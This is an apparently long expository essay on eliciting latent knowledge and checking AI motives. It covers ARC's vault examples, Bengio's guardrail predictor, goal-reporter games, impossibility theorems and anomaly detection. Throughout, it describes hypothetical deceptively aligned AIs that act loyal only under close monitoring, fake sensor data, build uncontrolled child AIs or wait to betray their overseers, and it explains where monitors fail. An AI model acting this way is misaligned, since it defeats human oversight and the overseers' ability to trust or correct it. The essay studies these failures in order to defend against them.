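Overseers know which results they want from an AI guarding a vault, but they know much less about what they want from an AI that makes plans for a whole society over decades. Narrow elicitation doesn't cover how good a plan's consequences are. Christiano and colleagues think overseers may be able to avoid that question. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can decide later what they want. Whether people are safe should also be fairly clear as long as things are going well, because if it is debatable whether they are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

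The reporter would still have to rule out many ways of faking a happy scene. The camera might be pointing at a video. The people in front of it might be robots, actors told to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. ARC thinks narrow answers can deal with these cases because each one breaks the normal chain of causes. The scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way.

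ARC then sketches how an AI could choose between plans using only answers of this kind. Suppose a woman called Ana oversees the AI. In a simple world without chance, the scheme has five steps:

1. The AI considers the possible worlds that its actions could lead to. Each contains people to whom Ana could hand over the decision, mostly versions of herself in the near future.
2. Ana asks what happens to each of them over the next 24 hours and picks her favourite. If tomorrow's Ana has had dinner when the AI locks the door tonight, but has missed it when the AI leaves the door unlocked, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
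3. That delegate picks her own favourite from the same set of worlds. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say.
4. The AI repeats step 3 many times, which produces a long line of delegates.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Nobody in the line of delegates has to judge the distant future before they are wise enough to. Today's Ana judges one day of her own life, which she understands, and relies on later delegates for the rest.

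The scheme rests on four assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open. People must be content for AI systems to look after the basics, as judged by present moral standards, and otherwise wait. The AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later. People must also be reasonable and able to do basic reasoning about their situation.

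Christiano and colleagues call this a rough proposal and list several problems with it. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, Ana would be choosing between probability distributions over delegates, and it is unclear how to combine the views of everyone in a distribution. A delegate might also find that the AI has no way to get her any food tonight and wish that it had acted differently last week. The AI should take that wish into account, but this makes the scheme considerably more complicated.

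Small errors could accumulate along the line of delegates. ARC accepts this risk because people already run it whenever what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. Another worry is that no AI could predict what people will think after a thousand rounds of delegation. ARC replies that the AI wouldn't need a detailed prediction. It would need to keep people safe, acquire influence that is useful for many purposes, and use that influence on their behalf once they know what they want. An AI with its own agenda would also have to reason about resources that later copies of itself would use to gain more resources, so the loyal AI's task should not be much harder.

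It might also be easier for the AI to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. ARC proposes having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making a world's inhabitants easy to please would not raise that world's score.

None of these steps requires anyone to know the AI's motives. But under the scheme, a loyal AI would spend a long time gathering influence and keeping people comfortable, and an AI that planned to keep the influence for itself might do exactly the same. The delegates' choices define a goal that people might be happy for an AI to have, but they don't show whether a particular AI has adopted it.

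### Noise and clever plans

Today's Ana can see that tomorrow's Ana has missed dinner, but she may not see that a skilful talker has led tomorrow's Ana into a view she would not really endorse, or that a virus has begun to change her values. A reporter could reveal that everyone is dead and the happy people on camera are fakes, but Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation generally can't distinguish subtle changes like Ana's from noise.

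A ten-second advertisement could turn a viewer into a paperclip maker five years later. The viewer might see it by chance, or because a marketer picked it for that effect. The physical events from the screen onwards are the same in both cases, and only the motive for showing the advertisement differs.

A more ambitious form of ELK might report such manipulation directly, but ARC doubts that the methods it has studied could do this, so it proposes using the rarity of manipulation instead. Ana could have watched any of many advertisements, and today she has no strong preference between them. Nearly all the resulting future versions of her would dislike a world full of paperclips, and the one who likes it is the one who saw the marketer's film.

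Suppose there are 1,000 such films. After 999 of them, the later Ana rates the paperclip plan at −1, and after the marketer's film she rates it at 100. If the AI consults only the Ana who will actually exist, who has seen the marketer's film, the plan scores 100. If it averages over all 1,000, the plan scores (100 − 999) / 1,000, or about −0.9, and the AI rejects it without anyone needing to know how the film worked or even that it was manipulative.

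The average has to include what other people might do, as well as the AI, because the marketer could be an outsider. The AI must therefore be able to reason about the marketer's options. ARC hopes that whatever abstract reasoning lets the AI anticipate an opponent's cleverness will also let it imagine the opponent choosing differently. It calls this "plausible but far from certain". Averaging also requires answers about situations that may never arise, which are difficult to get, as discussed earlier.

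Rarity can also mislead. Suppose people can think clearly only in something close to ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would favor the judgments people make after going mad. ARC therefore treats the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn, such as the argument that people are adapted to ordinary air. It doesn't accept the argument that a situation would have arisen anyway, since an opponent may have made sure that it would.

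### Knowing everything the agent knows

Before ELK, Christiano worked on a more general version of this approach under the name "informed oversight". He argued that an overseer can reward an agent adequately if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. A disloyal agent in training gains by finding an act it knows is harmful but the overseer rates highly. With an overseer this well informed, no such act exists, and the agent's motive makes no difference to which acts score well.

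In 2019, Christiano tried to make this condition more precise with the idea of "universality". Roughly, an overseer dominates an agent if, once we know what the overseer believes, learning what the agent believes would not change our minds. Suppose the overseers think a visitor has a 0.9 probability of being a guard, while the AI's internal workings suggest 0.5. The overseers dominate the AI on this question if we would still say 0.9 after hearing both figures. If we would lower our estimate, the AI has information they lack. A universal overseer would dominate every computation in some broad class.

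A reporter attached only to the SmartVault's predictor may not meet this standard, because the planner may know how and why it arrived at a sequence of actions, while the predictor may not. Similarly, a student who plagiarizes an essay from an obscure book has to open only that book, but a teacher who has only the essay might have to search ten million. The planner might propose sending a visitor a message that contains a 20-digit number. If the planner knows that the number opens the inner gate and the predictor does not, the reporter will honestly describe an ordinary message.

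Designers could try to address this by giving the reporter access to the planner as well. The predictor, planner and reporter could be three small heads on one large network, so that nearly all of the planner's knowledge would be in the part they share. Designers could also feed the planner's weights, activations and outputs into the reporter. Without such access, overseers might have to search through every computation the planner could have performed, which is hopeless for a complex planner.

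Access to the planner should reveal that the number opens the gate, because that is a belief about the world. It might not reveal why the planner wants the gate open. Informed oversight doesn't require knowing the motive, since overseers who know what the number does can refuse to send it. But they do need access to every part of the system that holds relevant knowledge, which the original SmartVault design does not provide.

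If the planner is a brute-force search, it has no information that the predictor lacks, but it can still find plans that the predictor misjudges. Suppose it searches a million plans, of which ten are excellent, and the predictor wrongly rates one in every 10,000 of the others as excellent. About 100 bad plans would then look as good as the ten excellent ones, and a plan picked from this group would have only about a 9% chance of being excellent. The reporter would still satisfy ARC's criterion, because it accurately reports the predictor's judgments, including the mistaken ones. This failure involves no bad motive, so verifying intent would not prevent it.

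### Simulated sensors and a child AI

Even an excellent predictor may not need to track what its overseers care about. Suppose a plan replaces the vault's sensor data with a simulation of what the sensors would have recorded if the AI had done nothing, and no later step restores the real data. The predictor has to forecast only the data, which the real diamond no longer affects. It could save computation by reusing the variable that stood for the real diamond to track the simulated one.

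A direct translator would then report on the wrong diamond. It would say the diamond is in the vault even if a thief had taken the real one. This answer probably doesn't violate ARC's criterion, because the predictor has stopped working out where the real diamond is. No part of the system has answered this simple physical question, although the plan contains enough information to do so.

The overseers could instead ask whether the plan tampers with the sensors. The predictor must in some way represent the switch to the simulation, because its shortcut is accurate only if the real data never return. An honest reporter should therefore reveal the tampering, and the overseers would reject the plan without knowing what happened to the diamond.

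This question might also fail to catch a cleverer plan. Suppose the AI builds a child AI that is more intelligent than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast the child's actions, but it can forecast that the sensor data will look as if nothing had happened. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. The predictor may therefore never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors. To catch this plan, overseers would have to ask whether it creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Other plans may require other questions, and the overseers can't be sure they have thought of every question they need to ask.

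One answer is that the AI can't exploit what it doesn't know. A predictor that doesn't know where the diamond is can't help anyone steal it, and an AI that can't foresee what its child will do can't use the child to carry out a precise betrayal. Overseers could also ask why nobody applied the same safety methods to the child as to its parent. This is a good answer when all of a system's knowledge is in one place, but it is weaker if a separate planner understands the scheme and the predictor doesn't. Access to the planner is meant to close that gap. The answer also doesn't protect against accidents, since a child AI could do great harm that its parent neither wanted nor foresaw.

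Overseers might end the series of questions by asking whether the ordinary explanation holds, meaning that a working camera is pointing at the real diamond. Narrow elicitation is meant to answer this question. The predictor knows that this explanation is false in the simulated-sensor case and should be unsure about it in the child-AI case. If overseers reject every plan for which the reporter can't confirm the explanation, they avoid both cases, though they will also reject some harmless plans that are merely hard to follow.

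### A predictor without goals

Another approach is to give the overseer a source of information built separately from the agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals. It could act as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high.

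Its training data would record most human writing as statements somebody made. If a document claims X, the data record that someone wrote X, and the system treats the truth of X as one possible cause of their writing it. Users can then ask for the probability that X is true rather than the probability that a person would say it. This is meant to address the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, although the inventors don't claim to have solved ELK.

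Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have since made a formal case that the predictor itself is unlikely to be dangerous. Training would reward it only for fitting a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of some harm by at least a fixed amount, α. If the harm has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The same test can apply to another AI's actions, provided there is a safe default to fall back on.

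For example, if the probability of harm is 1% when the system does nothing and 2% when it acts, acting raises the log-odds by about 0.7. A guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks the action, and one with α = 1 allows it. Even a low threshold can allow a long series of actions that is dangerous as a whole. If each of ten actions adds 0.4 to the log-odds and the increases add up, a guardrail with α = 0.5 allows all ten, and the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 36%. The proof therefore uses a separate limit on the added risk from the whole series, and Bengio and colleagues say designers must check or assume that even an ideal predictor would stay within it.

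The main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would exceed this overall limit even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

We group the predictors that could exist before training so that each group covers a narrow range of loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

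Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, while the guardrail wrongly approves every turn. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. But mistakes that served a hidden goal would share a cause, so they would not be independent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so it depends on the true values of R and C, which nobody can compute directly. Tests could show that R is larger than claimed, but tests alone could not establish that it is small.

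LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the chance of a dangerous result extremely small under stated conditions. These conditions exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, deliberate misuse, and attacks that use misleading queries. Someone must also specify the harm in advance, and the paper concedes that specifying it well enough to withstand strong optimisation might already amount to solving alignment. The predictor is still a proposal, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says its designers are still building it.

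The 2026 design requires the predictor to state its reasoning explicitly and check that its statements are consistent, which should expose the beliefs it can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might have other beliefs that it can't express. They argue that the safety guarantee does not require solving ELK fully, because a hidden optimiser inside the predictor would either show up in its explanations or have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, which is the unlikely pattern that the theorem covers.

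The theorem covers only goals that might arise inside the predictor, not those of the agent it monitors. To judge the agent's goals, the predictor must meet the same requirement as an informed overseer. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues left open whether a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety with a powerful agent, especially one that hides its goals. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

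Even a very intelligent guardrail has to account for the agent's motives if a plan's consequences depend on what the agent chooses to do later. Suppose the AI that lets guards in to gain control of the building now asks for that control. Granting the request is worth 100 to the principal if the AI is loyal and −1,000 if it is disloyal. The overseers should agree only if the probability that it is disloyal is below one-eleventh, or about 9%. Its good record is consistent with both possibilities, so the overseers have to judge its motives to predict the consequences.

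The 2026 paper treats intentions as unobservable, so a predictor can only infer their probability. It suggests looking for statistical evidence of intention in outcomes that a system reliably produces but aimless behaviour would almost never reach, an approach that resembles ARC's remedy for manipulation. This helps once the system has done something unusual, but the AI in the vault has so far done only what a loyal AI would do. An honest predictor might justifiably put the probability that it is disloyal at 50%. The overseers could then refuse safely, but they would have to refuse a loyal AI for the same reason.

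### A good training signal and a hidden goal

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into "outer" and "inner" parts. Outer alignment means finding a training signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained AI pursues the goal behind that signal, rather than merely acting as if it did during training. Nearly all the methods so far in this section address outer alignment.

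Christiano and colleagues illustrate their hopes with Cakey, an AI whose training rewards delicious cakes. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes full marks for ever. Their plan for getting Cakey's skills without Cakey has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would enable a person with AI assistance to make cakes just as good.
2. Use ELK to translate any incomprehensible model of the world in those instructions into terms people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
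3. Have the assisted person score predicted futures, favouring those that keep people safe, preserve their options and let future people decide what to aim for.
4. Train a new AI on a model of those scores.

ARC believes that a worst-case solution to ELK could be part of a full solution to outer alignment, and that the second step of that full solution contains much of the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues also think the scorer would need only mundane, unambiguous facts, so narrow elicitation would be enough. They describe the other steps as rough and likely to change.

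Their claim about inner alignment is weaker. They expect a solution to ELK to "help put a significant dent" in the problem, but they identify the last step as the gap because it might produce a deceptively aligned AI. Perfect scoring can't rule this out, because an AI that proposes the best available plan every time during training deserves full marks whatever its motive.

ARC gives two reasons for thinking that ELK research would still help. First, solving ELK and preventing deceptive alignment both require a "regulariser", something added to training that favours an honest model over a different one with the same loss. Learning how to favour the direct translator over the human simulator might therefore also suggest how to favour a loyal AI over a deceptive one. Second, researchers might avoid training an agent at all if they could extract what it would have known in a form that people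 can use, as the first step does with Cakey's baking. Both ideas need further research, and an honest reporter alone would not achieve either.

An honest reporter would let overseers keep checking plans after deployment. If a deceptively aligned AI proposed a plainly harmful plan, it would fail the check, even though it had never received a bad score in training. It would do better to wait for a decision that nobody had time to check, or to ask for something like control of the building, where the harm depends on what it does next.

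## Applying the worst-case standard to motives

A deceptively aligned AI could wait out checks on its plans, so it would help overseers to be able to ask about its goal and trust the answer. This would require a goal reporter, which would answer questions about a system's goals the way an ELK reporter answers questions about the world. ARC wants a solution to ELK to work no matter how training has shaped the system internally. Overseers would want the same of a goal reporter, because they worry most about the motives of systems whose internal workings nobody understands.

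### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution to ELK by playing a game. A "builder" proposes ways to train a reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a case in which each proposal fails. A round has up to five moves:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the AI might work internally and how people might answer the training questions.
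3. The builder describes the reporter that training should find in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
5. The builder may argue that the case makes no sense, or that training would find the right reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker tries another case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. ARC hopes to find either a strategy that nobody can break or a test case that defeats every strategy and casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

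A test case only has to be possible, not likely. ARC doubts that any real network reasons with one tidy Bayes net, but a network could reason that way about some things, so ARC rejects any strategy that fails on Bayes nets. To win, the breaker must show that the AI gave a bad answer when it unambiguously knew a better one.

### Playing the game with goals

The game in ARC's report uses questions about the world, so the rounds below extend its moves to goals by analogy. Suppose the builder starts with planners whose scoring rules people wrote. One planner keeps thieves out of the vault, another saves electricity, and a third opens the door as often as it can. People know each goal for certain, and the builder trains the goal reporter on their answers.

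The breaker replies with the wary AI, which values a thief's entry but fears being caught. Here the AI is an explicit planner that stores a score for each outcome and compares plans by their total scores. The right reporter would read those scores, while a bad one would state the goal that people would infer from the AI's beliefs and actions. Both reporters answer correctly about the training planners, whose behavior makes their goals obvious. But when the wary AI expects close monitoring, the bad reporter says the AI is trying to keep thieves out. That answer is clearly false, so the breaker wins the round.

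In ARC's diamond example, the builder could have an operator tamper with the vault and label the results. Similarly, for goals, one team could train planners with hidden goals while another team sees only their behaviour. Researchers have since trained models with hidden goals. The breaker could reply, as with diamonds, that a bad reporter could check for every disguise such a team might think of, get all the training labels right, and still miss a goal that nobody thought of hiding.

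Labels for a planner's goal are also less reliable than labels for a diamond's location. Someone who swaps a diamond for a fake knows where the real one is, but someone who trains a planner to like thieves knows only what the training rewarded. The planner may have learned to like something else that accompanied thieves in training, such as an open door after dark. Cases with a known true goal are therefore scarce, and the most certain ones involve hand-written planners, which resemble trained networks least.

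In ARC's later rounds, the builder uses AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the world until they can follow what the predictor knows. The breaker objects that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science, so people could fall behind again. Even if people adopted the best available model of the world, it might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. A planner could likewise score outcomes by a quantity that people have no name for and that has so far been high whenever the diamond was safe. It would then be hard to say whether the claim "it is trying to keep the diamond safe" was false.

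ARC gives an example of a question with this defect. Overseers who believe that a miasma causes flu are questioning an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill at a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, since the word picks out something real behind that pattern of illness. If a terrorist poisoned the ten guests, it should say that there was none. But ARC would not accept a mistake about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' theory is too poor to make the right answer unambiguous. "Goal" may be a word of this kind. It works well for people and for planners with a written score, but it may fit badly where a system has only habits that together favour some outcome and does not explicitly represent that outcome.

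This ambiguity makes the game easier for the builder, because the breaker loses whenever nobody can say that an answer was definitely wrong. A goal reporter might survive every round only because the disputed cases have no agreed answer, and its survival would then be poor evidence that overseers could rely on it.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

The planner with a stored score is still a fair test because the right answer is clear in that case. Better data did not rule out the bad reporter, so ARC's next step is to try regularisers, meaning penalties that depend on how the reporter works internally.

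ARC first considers penalizing complexity. A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the model of people has a fixed size, and the translator grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as fundamental fields, a rule for counting the people in a room has to work up through atoms, molecules and solid bodies. With enough layers, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

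Whether a complexity penalty selects an honest reporter of a system's goals depends on how the system stores them. A short scoring rule in familiar terms would be easy to translate, so the penalty might well select the honest reporter. If the goal lies in thousands of learned habits, an honest reporter has to summarise them all, while one that imitates human judgement still needs only the assumptions people use to infer motives from conduct.

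ARC considers a penalty on computation time more promising. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so a direct translator can reuse the result, whereas a human simulator has to infer an answer from scratch. The breaker replies that the inference needed for the training questions may be easy. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of questions might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage, but they leave this open. An explicit planner also gives an honest reporter something to reuse, since it applies its score every time it compares two plans. A system with only habits has never computed its goal, so an honest reporter would have to work out how the system would act in many situations, and a penalty on computation would favour a quick guess.

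ARC also tries penalising reporters that use results from late in the predictor's computation. A human simulator depends on the predicted video, which comes at the very end, while a direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has established that the robber took the diamond. But if the robber rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal, the predictor computes that people will see a diamond before it computes whether the diamond will be there. A reporter that stops at the earliest convincing sign would then report the diamond as safe.

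The bad reporter can escape this penalty in the case of the wary AI, as it could with the robber. The penalty initially looks promising for goals because a planner must score its options before it can choose one, and the bad reporter waits for the choice. But once the wary AI has concluded that it is being closely monitored, its conduct is already certain to look loyal, however particular plans score, so the bad reporter can answer at that point.

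Another of ARC's penalties would catch reporters whose answers are inconsistent across cases. If tampering is obvious in one situation and invisible in an almost identical one, a human simulator reports it only in the first, and this inconsistency may expose it. ARC worries that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. This would be easy for goals, because people expect a goal to stay the same across situations, so a reporter that always describes a well-behaved AI as loyal never contradicts itself.

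### What feedback on behaviour can guarantee

ARC's counterexamples are informal, but Friedl and colleagues prove a related result using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the utility that training rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

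In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature because they can look up the temperature. They cannot do this for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable, given everything it observes. In symbols, an honest answer y about a variable Y satisfies

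P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other possible value y′, where P is the agent's own probability. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy can honestly give a wrong decision when they make a mistake. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them. He overrules them honestly and is wrong through his own fault. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer, honesty and truthfulness coincide.

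Overseers at the vault would need more than this kind of honesty. "The visitor is a guard" is the honest answer whether the AI puts the probability at 0.9 or 0.6, but the loyal AI opens the door only at 0.9. ARC's reporter could give the probability itself.

The proof about training starts from what Friedl and colleagues call goal–environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have exactly the same optimal policies under all the conditions included in training. Training at the vault would be ambiguous if monitoring were always close and every visitor had a guard probability of 0.9 or 0.5, because the loyal AI and the wary AI would then make the same choices.

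Lemma 1 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns an agent that is optimal for the unintended utility function under all conditions. In training, its policies are also optimal for the intended function, so a training strategy that might produce any optimal agent might produce this one. If the two functions differ substantially outside training, the agent will perform very badly on the intended one there. At the vault, the wary AI would start to let in doubtful visitors once monitoring lapsed. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

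Two theorems apply the idea to honesty. In both, an evaluator rewards answers that it believes are true. In Theorem 5.1, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every optimal agent then reproduces those mistakes and is therefore dishonest. In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions. An honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator then earn the same reward, so a strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. The AI might learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would pass, and these differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

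The theorems prove less than the paper's title suggests. Theorem 5.2 and Lemma 1 show that a bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. They apply to strategies that evaluate agents by behaviour alone and have no preference among those that behave optimally in training. ARC's penalties depend on the reporter's internals, so the proof doesn't cover them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from a system's internals as feedback. Their formal treatment also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question names one of these variables, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Theorem 5.1 also requires, among other conditions, that the agent makes a single decision, which affects nothing in its environment except its own reward.

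Friedl and colleagues do not discuss goal reporters, but their argument seems to extend to them. Suppose the variable is another AI's goal, and people reward the reporter for naming the goal they believe that AI has. If people are always right in training but a deceptively aligned system would fool them later, Theorem 5.2 implies that the reporter may have learned only to say what people would think. Theorem 5.1 is more worrying for goals than for diamonds because people tend to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and a reporter could learn to predict that mistake. Both inferences assume that the other AI's goal is a variable with a definite value and a name people share. That assumption is doubtful for systems that run on habits.

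### Good behaviour for the usual reason

Overseers might avoid naming the goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, proposes checking whether behaviour that looks good happened for the usual reason. In the vault example, researchers would collect many cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. They would then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, of why it keeps predicting the same complicated pattern of pixels. One explanation might be that light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, a detector would check whether that explanation still holds.

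If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage is unchanged, but the explanation that the diamond's atoms stayed put no longer holds. This is true even if the fake is a perfect copy, because the atoms were replaced rather than left alone. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, so it could flag an ordinary-looking input and pass a strange one.

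Christiano thinks the method might also expose deceptive alignment. He imagines a video predictor that secretly wants paperclips. It forecasts accurately in training because it expects this to help it survive, then gives false forecasts after deployment to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, its answers vary with its strategy. If a detector noticed the change, people could shut the system down and retrain it, although Christiano warns that even a temporary shutdown could sometimes be catastrophic. In a 2023 episode of AXRP, Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on both ELK and this proposal, discussed it as a way to get warning of a "treacherous turn" without knowing exactly what bad behaviour looks like.

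Whether an AI's reason for acting has changed depends on what counts as a reason. David Matolcsi, who used to work on ARC's theoretical research, argued in 2025 that a scheming AI betrays people for the same reason that it behaved well, since both were the best available way to gain power. The wary AI supports this, because it makes the same calculation whether or not it is closely monitored, and only the numbers differ. A detector would notice a change if it described the AI's reason as "the expected penalty exceeded the gain", but not if it described it as "this was the better option by its own score".

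Defining reasons more narrowly can cause false alarms. Matolcsi gives the example of a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond. A loyal AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. A strict detector would still raise the alarm, because the process that kept the diamond in the vault was unlike anything in the training set. Matolcsi expected false alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a thief used an unfamiliar drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary act in a thousand, an AI that performed a million acts would set off a thousand false alarms, and overseers would have to find any real betrayal among them.

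ARC's answer to this problem relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half of the steps in an honest plan, the thief may get away with the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Deleting half of the steps in a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several gaps. There are too many ways to delete steps for a detector to try them all. An AI could hire people to tamper, which makes the plan harder to take apart. If a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so an honest plan looks like tampering. The test would be even less useful against an AI that has so far only let guards in to win control of the building, because it has not yet faked anything.

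The last case also shows why anomaly detection can't replace knowledge of the goal. Anomaly detection compares each act with a set of reference cases, and if a disloyal AI produced those cases, its disloyal reason is the usual one. When paulfchristiano (2022) posted the proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter called Vaniver suggested that the typical important case would be a system "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". To detect unusual reasons, overseers need to know what the system wanted in the reference cases. They could assume this if they had built the reference set from a system they already trusted, but then they would have verified that system's intent by other means.

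The method may still be useful within those limits. The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* trained detectors on models' internal features, and on some tasks they separated normal from anomalous cases very well. The paper proposes using such detectors to flag suspect training examples for people to investigate or discard, where a missed anomaly need not be a disaster.

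### Estimating rare failures

Low-probability estimation, which ARC took up later, doesn't require knowing a model's reasons or its goals. Researchers choose a kind of output they fear and a range of inputs, then estimate how often the model would produce that output, even if it is too rare to show up in tests. If an AI would open the door improperly in one case in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing this, but it would happen about ten times in ten billion real decisions. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might reveal the danger before anyone observes an example.

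This could expose the wary AI without anyone asking what it wants. The feared output is opening the door to a visitor whose guard probability is below five-sixths, and the inputs include the rare nights when the AI thinks monitoring is weak. But people have to describe both the outputs and the inputs beforehand. They can do this for a door, but they would find it much harder to specify the circumstances in which an AI controls the whole building and everything it might then do that they would regret.

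Anomaly detection and low-probability estimation both depend on the same unfinished research into explaining a model's behaviour. In 2022, ARC was working on defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations in practice. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them in practice would prove impossible.

By 2025, Matolcsi's main worry was that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. He was also unimpressed by an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines correct behaviour and a detector must notice when a fast, untrusted one departs from it. A strong chess program often picks the same move as a search of every continuation, but the two may have no matching parts for a detector to compare.

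### Whether a reporter can keep up

Even a reporter that works today might fail as the system it reads becomes more capable. In a critique of several alignment proposals, Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not. He applies this to a version of ELK that he attributes to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, though he warns that he may have misunderstood it. In this version, developers train the reporter alongside the AI and use it to catch bad intentions early enough to train them away.

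Soares raises three difficulties. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from training, as most human technology comes from culture rather than genes, so more training might not correct what went wrong. Second, the AI's concepts might change beyond recognition. He compares the developers to people who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and learn to read the visual cortex very well, but whose tools are useless when one species starts doing topology. Third, if the reporter did keep up with these changes, it would have become highly capable too, and something would have to keep it honest.

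Christiano replied that these objections were too vague to test. ARC asks how to find a good reporter after one small training step, given a good one before it, so the reporter changes along with the system rather than being a separate mind trying to decode an alien one. He listed other ways an AI might gain abilities, such as searching for policies internally, selecting among competing patterns of thought, reasoning about how to think better, and running new algorithms. He said that some of these pose real problems but none looked fatal, and that an AI that was aligned so far would itself try to stay aligned as it adopted new methods. He asked critics to describe a particular computation that would defeat the reporter.

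His demand is reasonable for questions about diamonds, where such a description would settle the matter. Another participant objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case a method that starts from concrete cases could miss it. This objection is stronger for goals. People can say exactly what a reporter gets wrong about a diamond's location, but they can't yet say what a correct report would be for many of the systems whose motives they want to check.

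The step-by-step approach also fits beliefs better than goals. It needs a good reporter to start from, and early in training a system may not have a goal to report. If a goal forms gradually out of habits, no single step turns "it has no goal" from true to false. A goal can also change while the system's beliefs about the world stay the same, so a reporter that tracked those beliefs perfectly could miss the change.

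### Worst cases and actual systems

ARC argues for the worst-case standard mainly because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might soon stop working, with little warning and little time to invent another. Christiano and colleagues also find the standard practical, because they can reject several strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%. The group thought the search worthwhile even if it failed, since people would learn from it what to measure and where other methods stop being reliable.

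Deceptive alignment makes the argument about time stronger for motives than for facts. People will sometimes catch a reporter's errors about diamonds by looking in the vault. But if a goal reporter describes a disloyal AI that is waiting to act as loyal, there may be no contrary evidence until the AI acts. Good results on ordinary systems would therefore be weak evidence that the reporter is right about such an AI.

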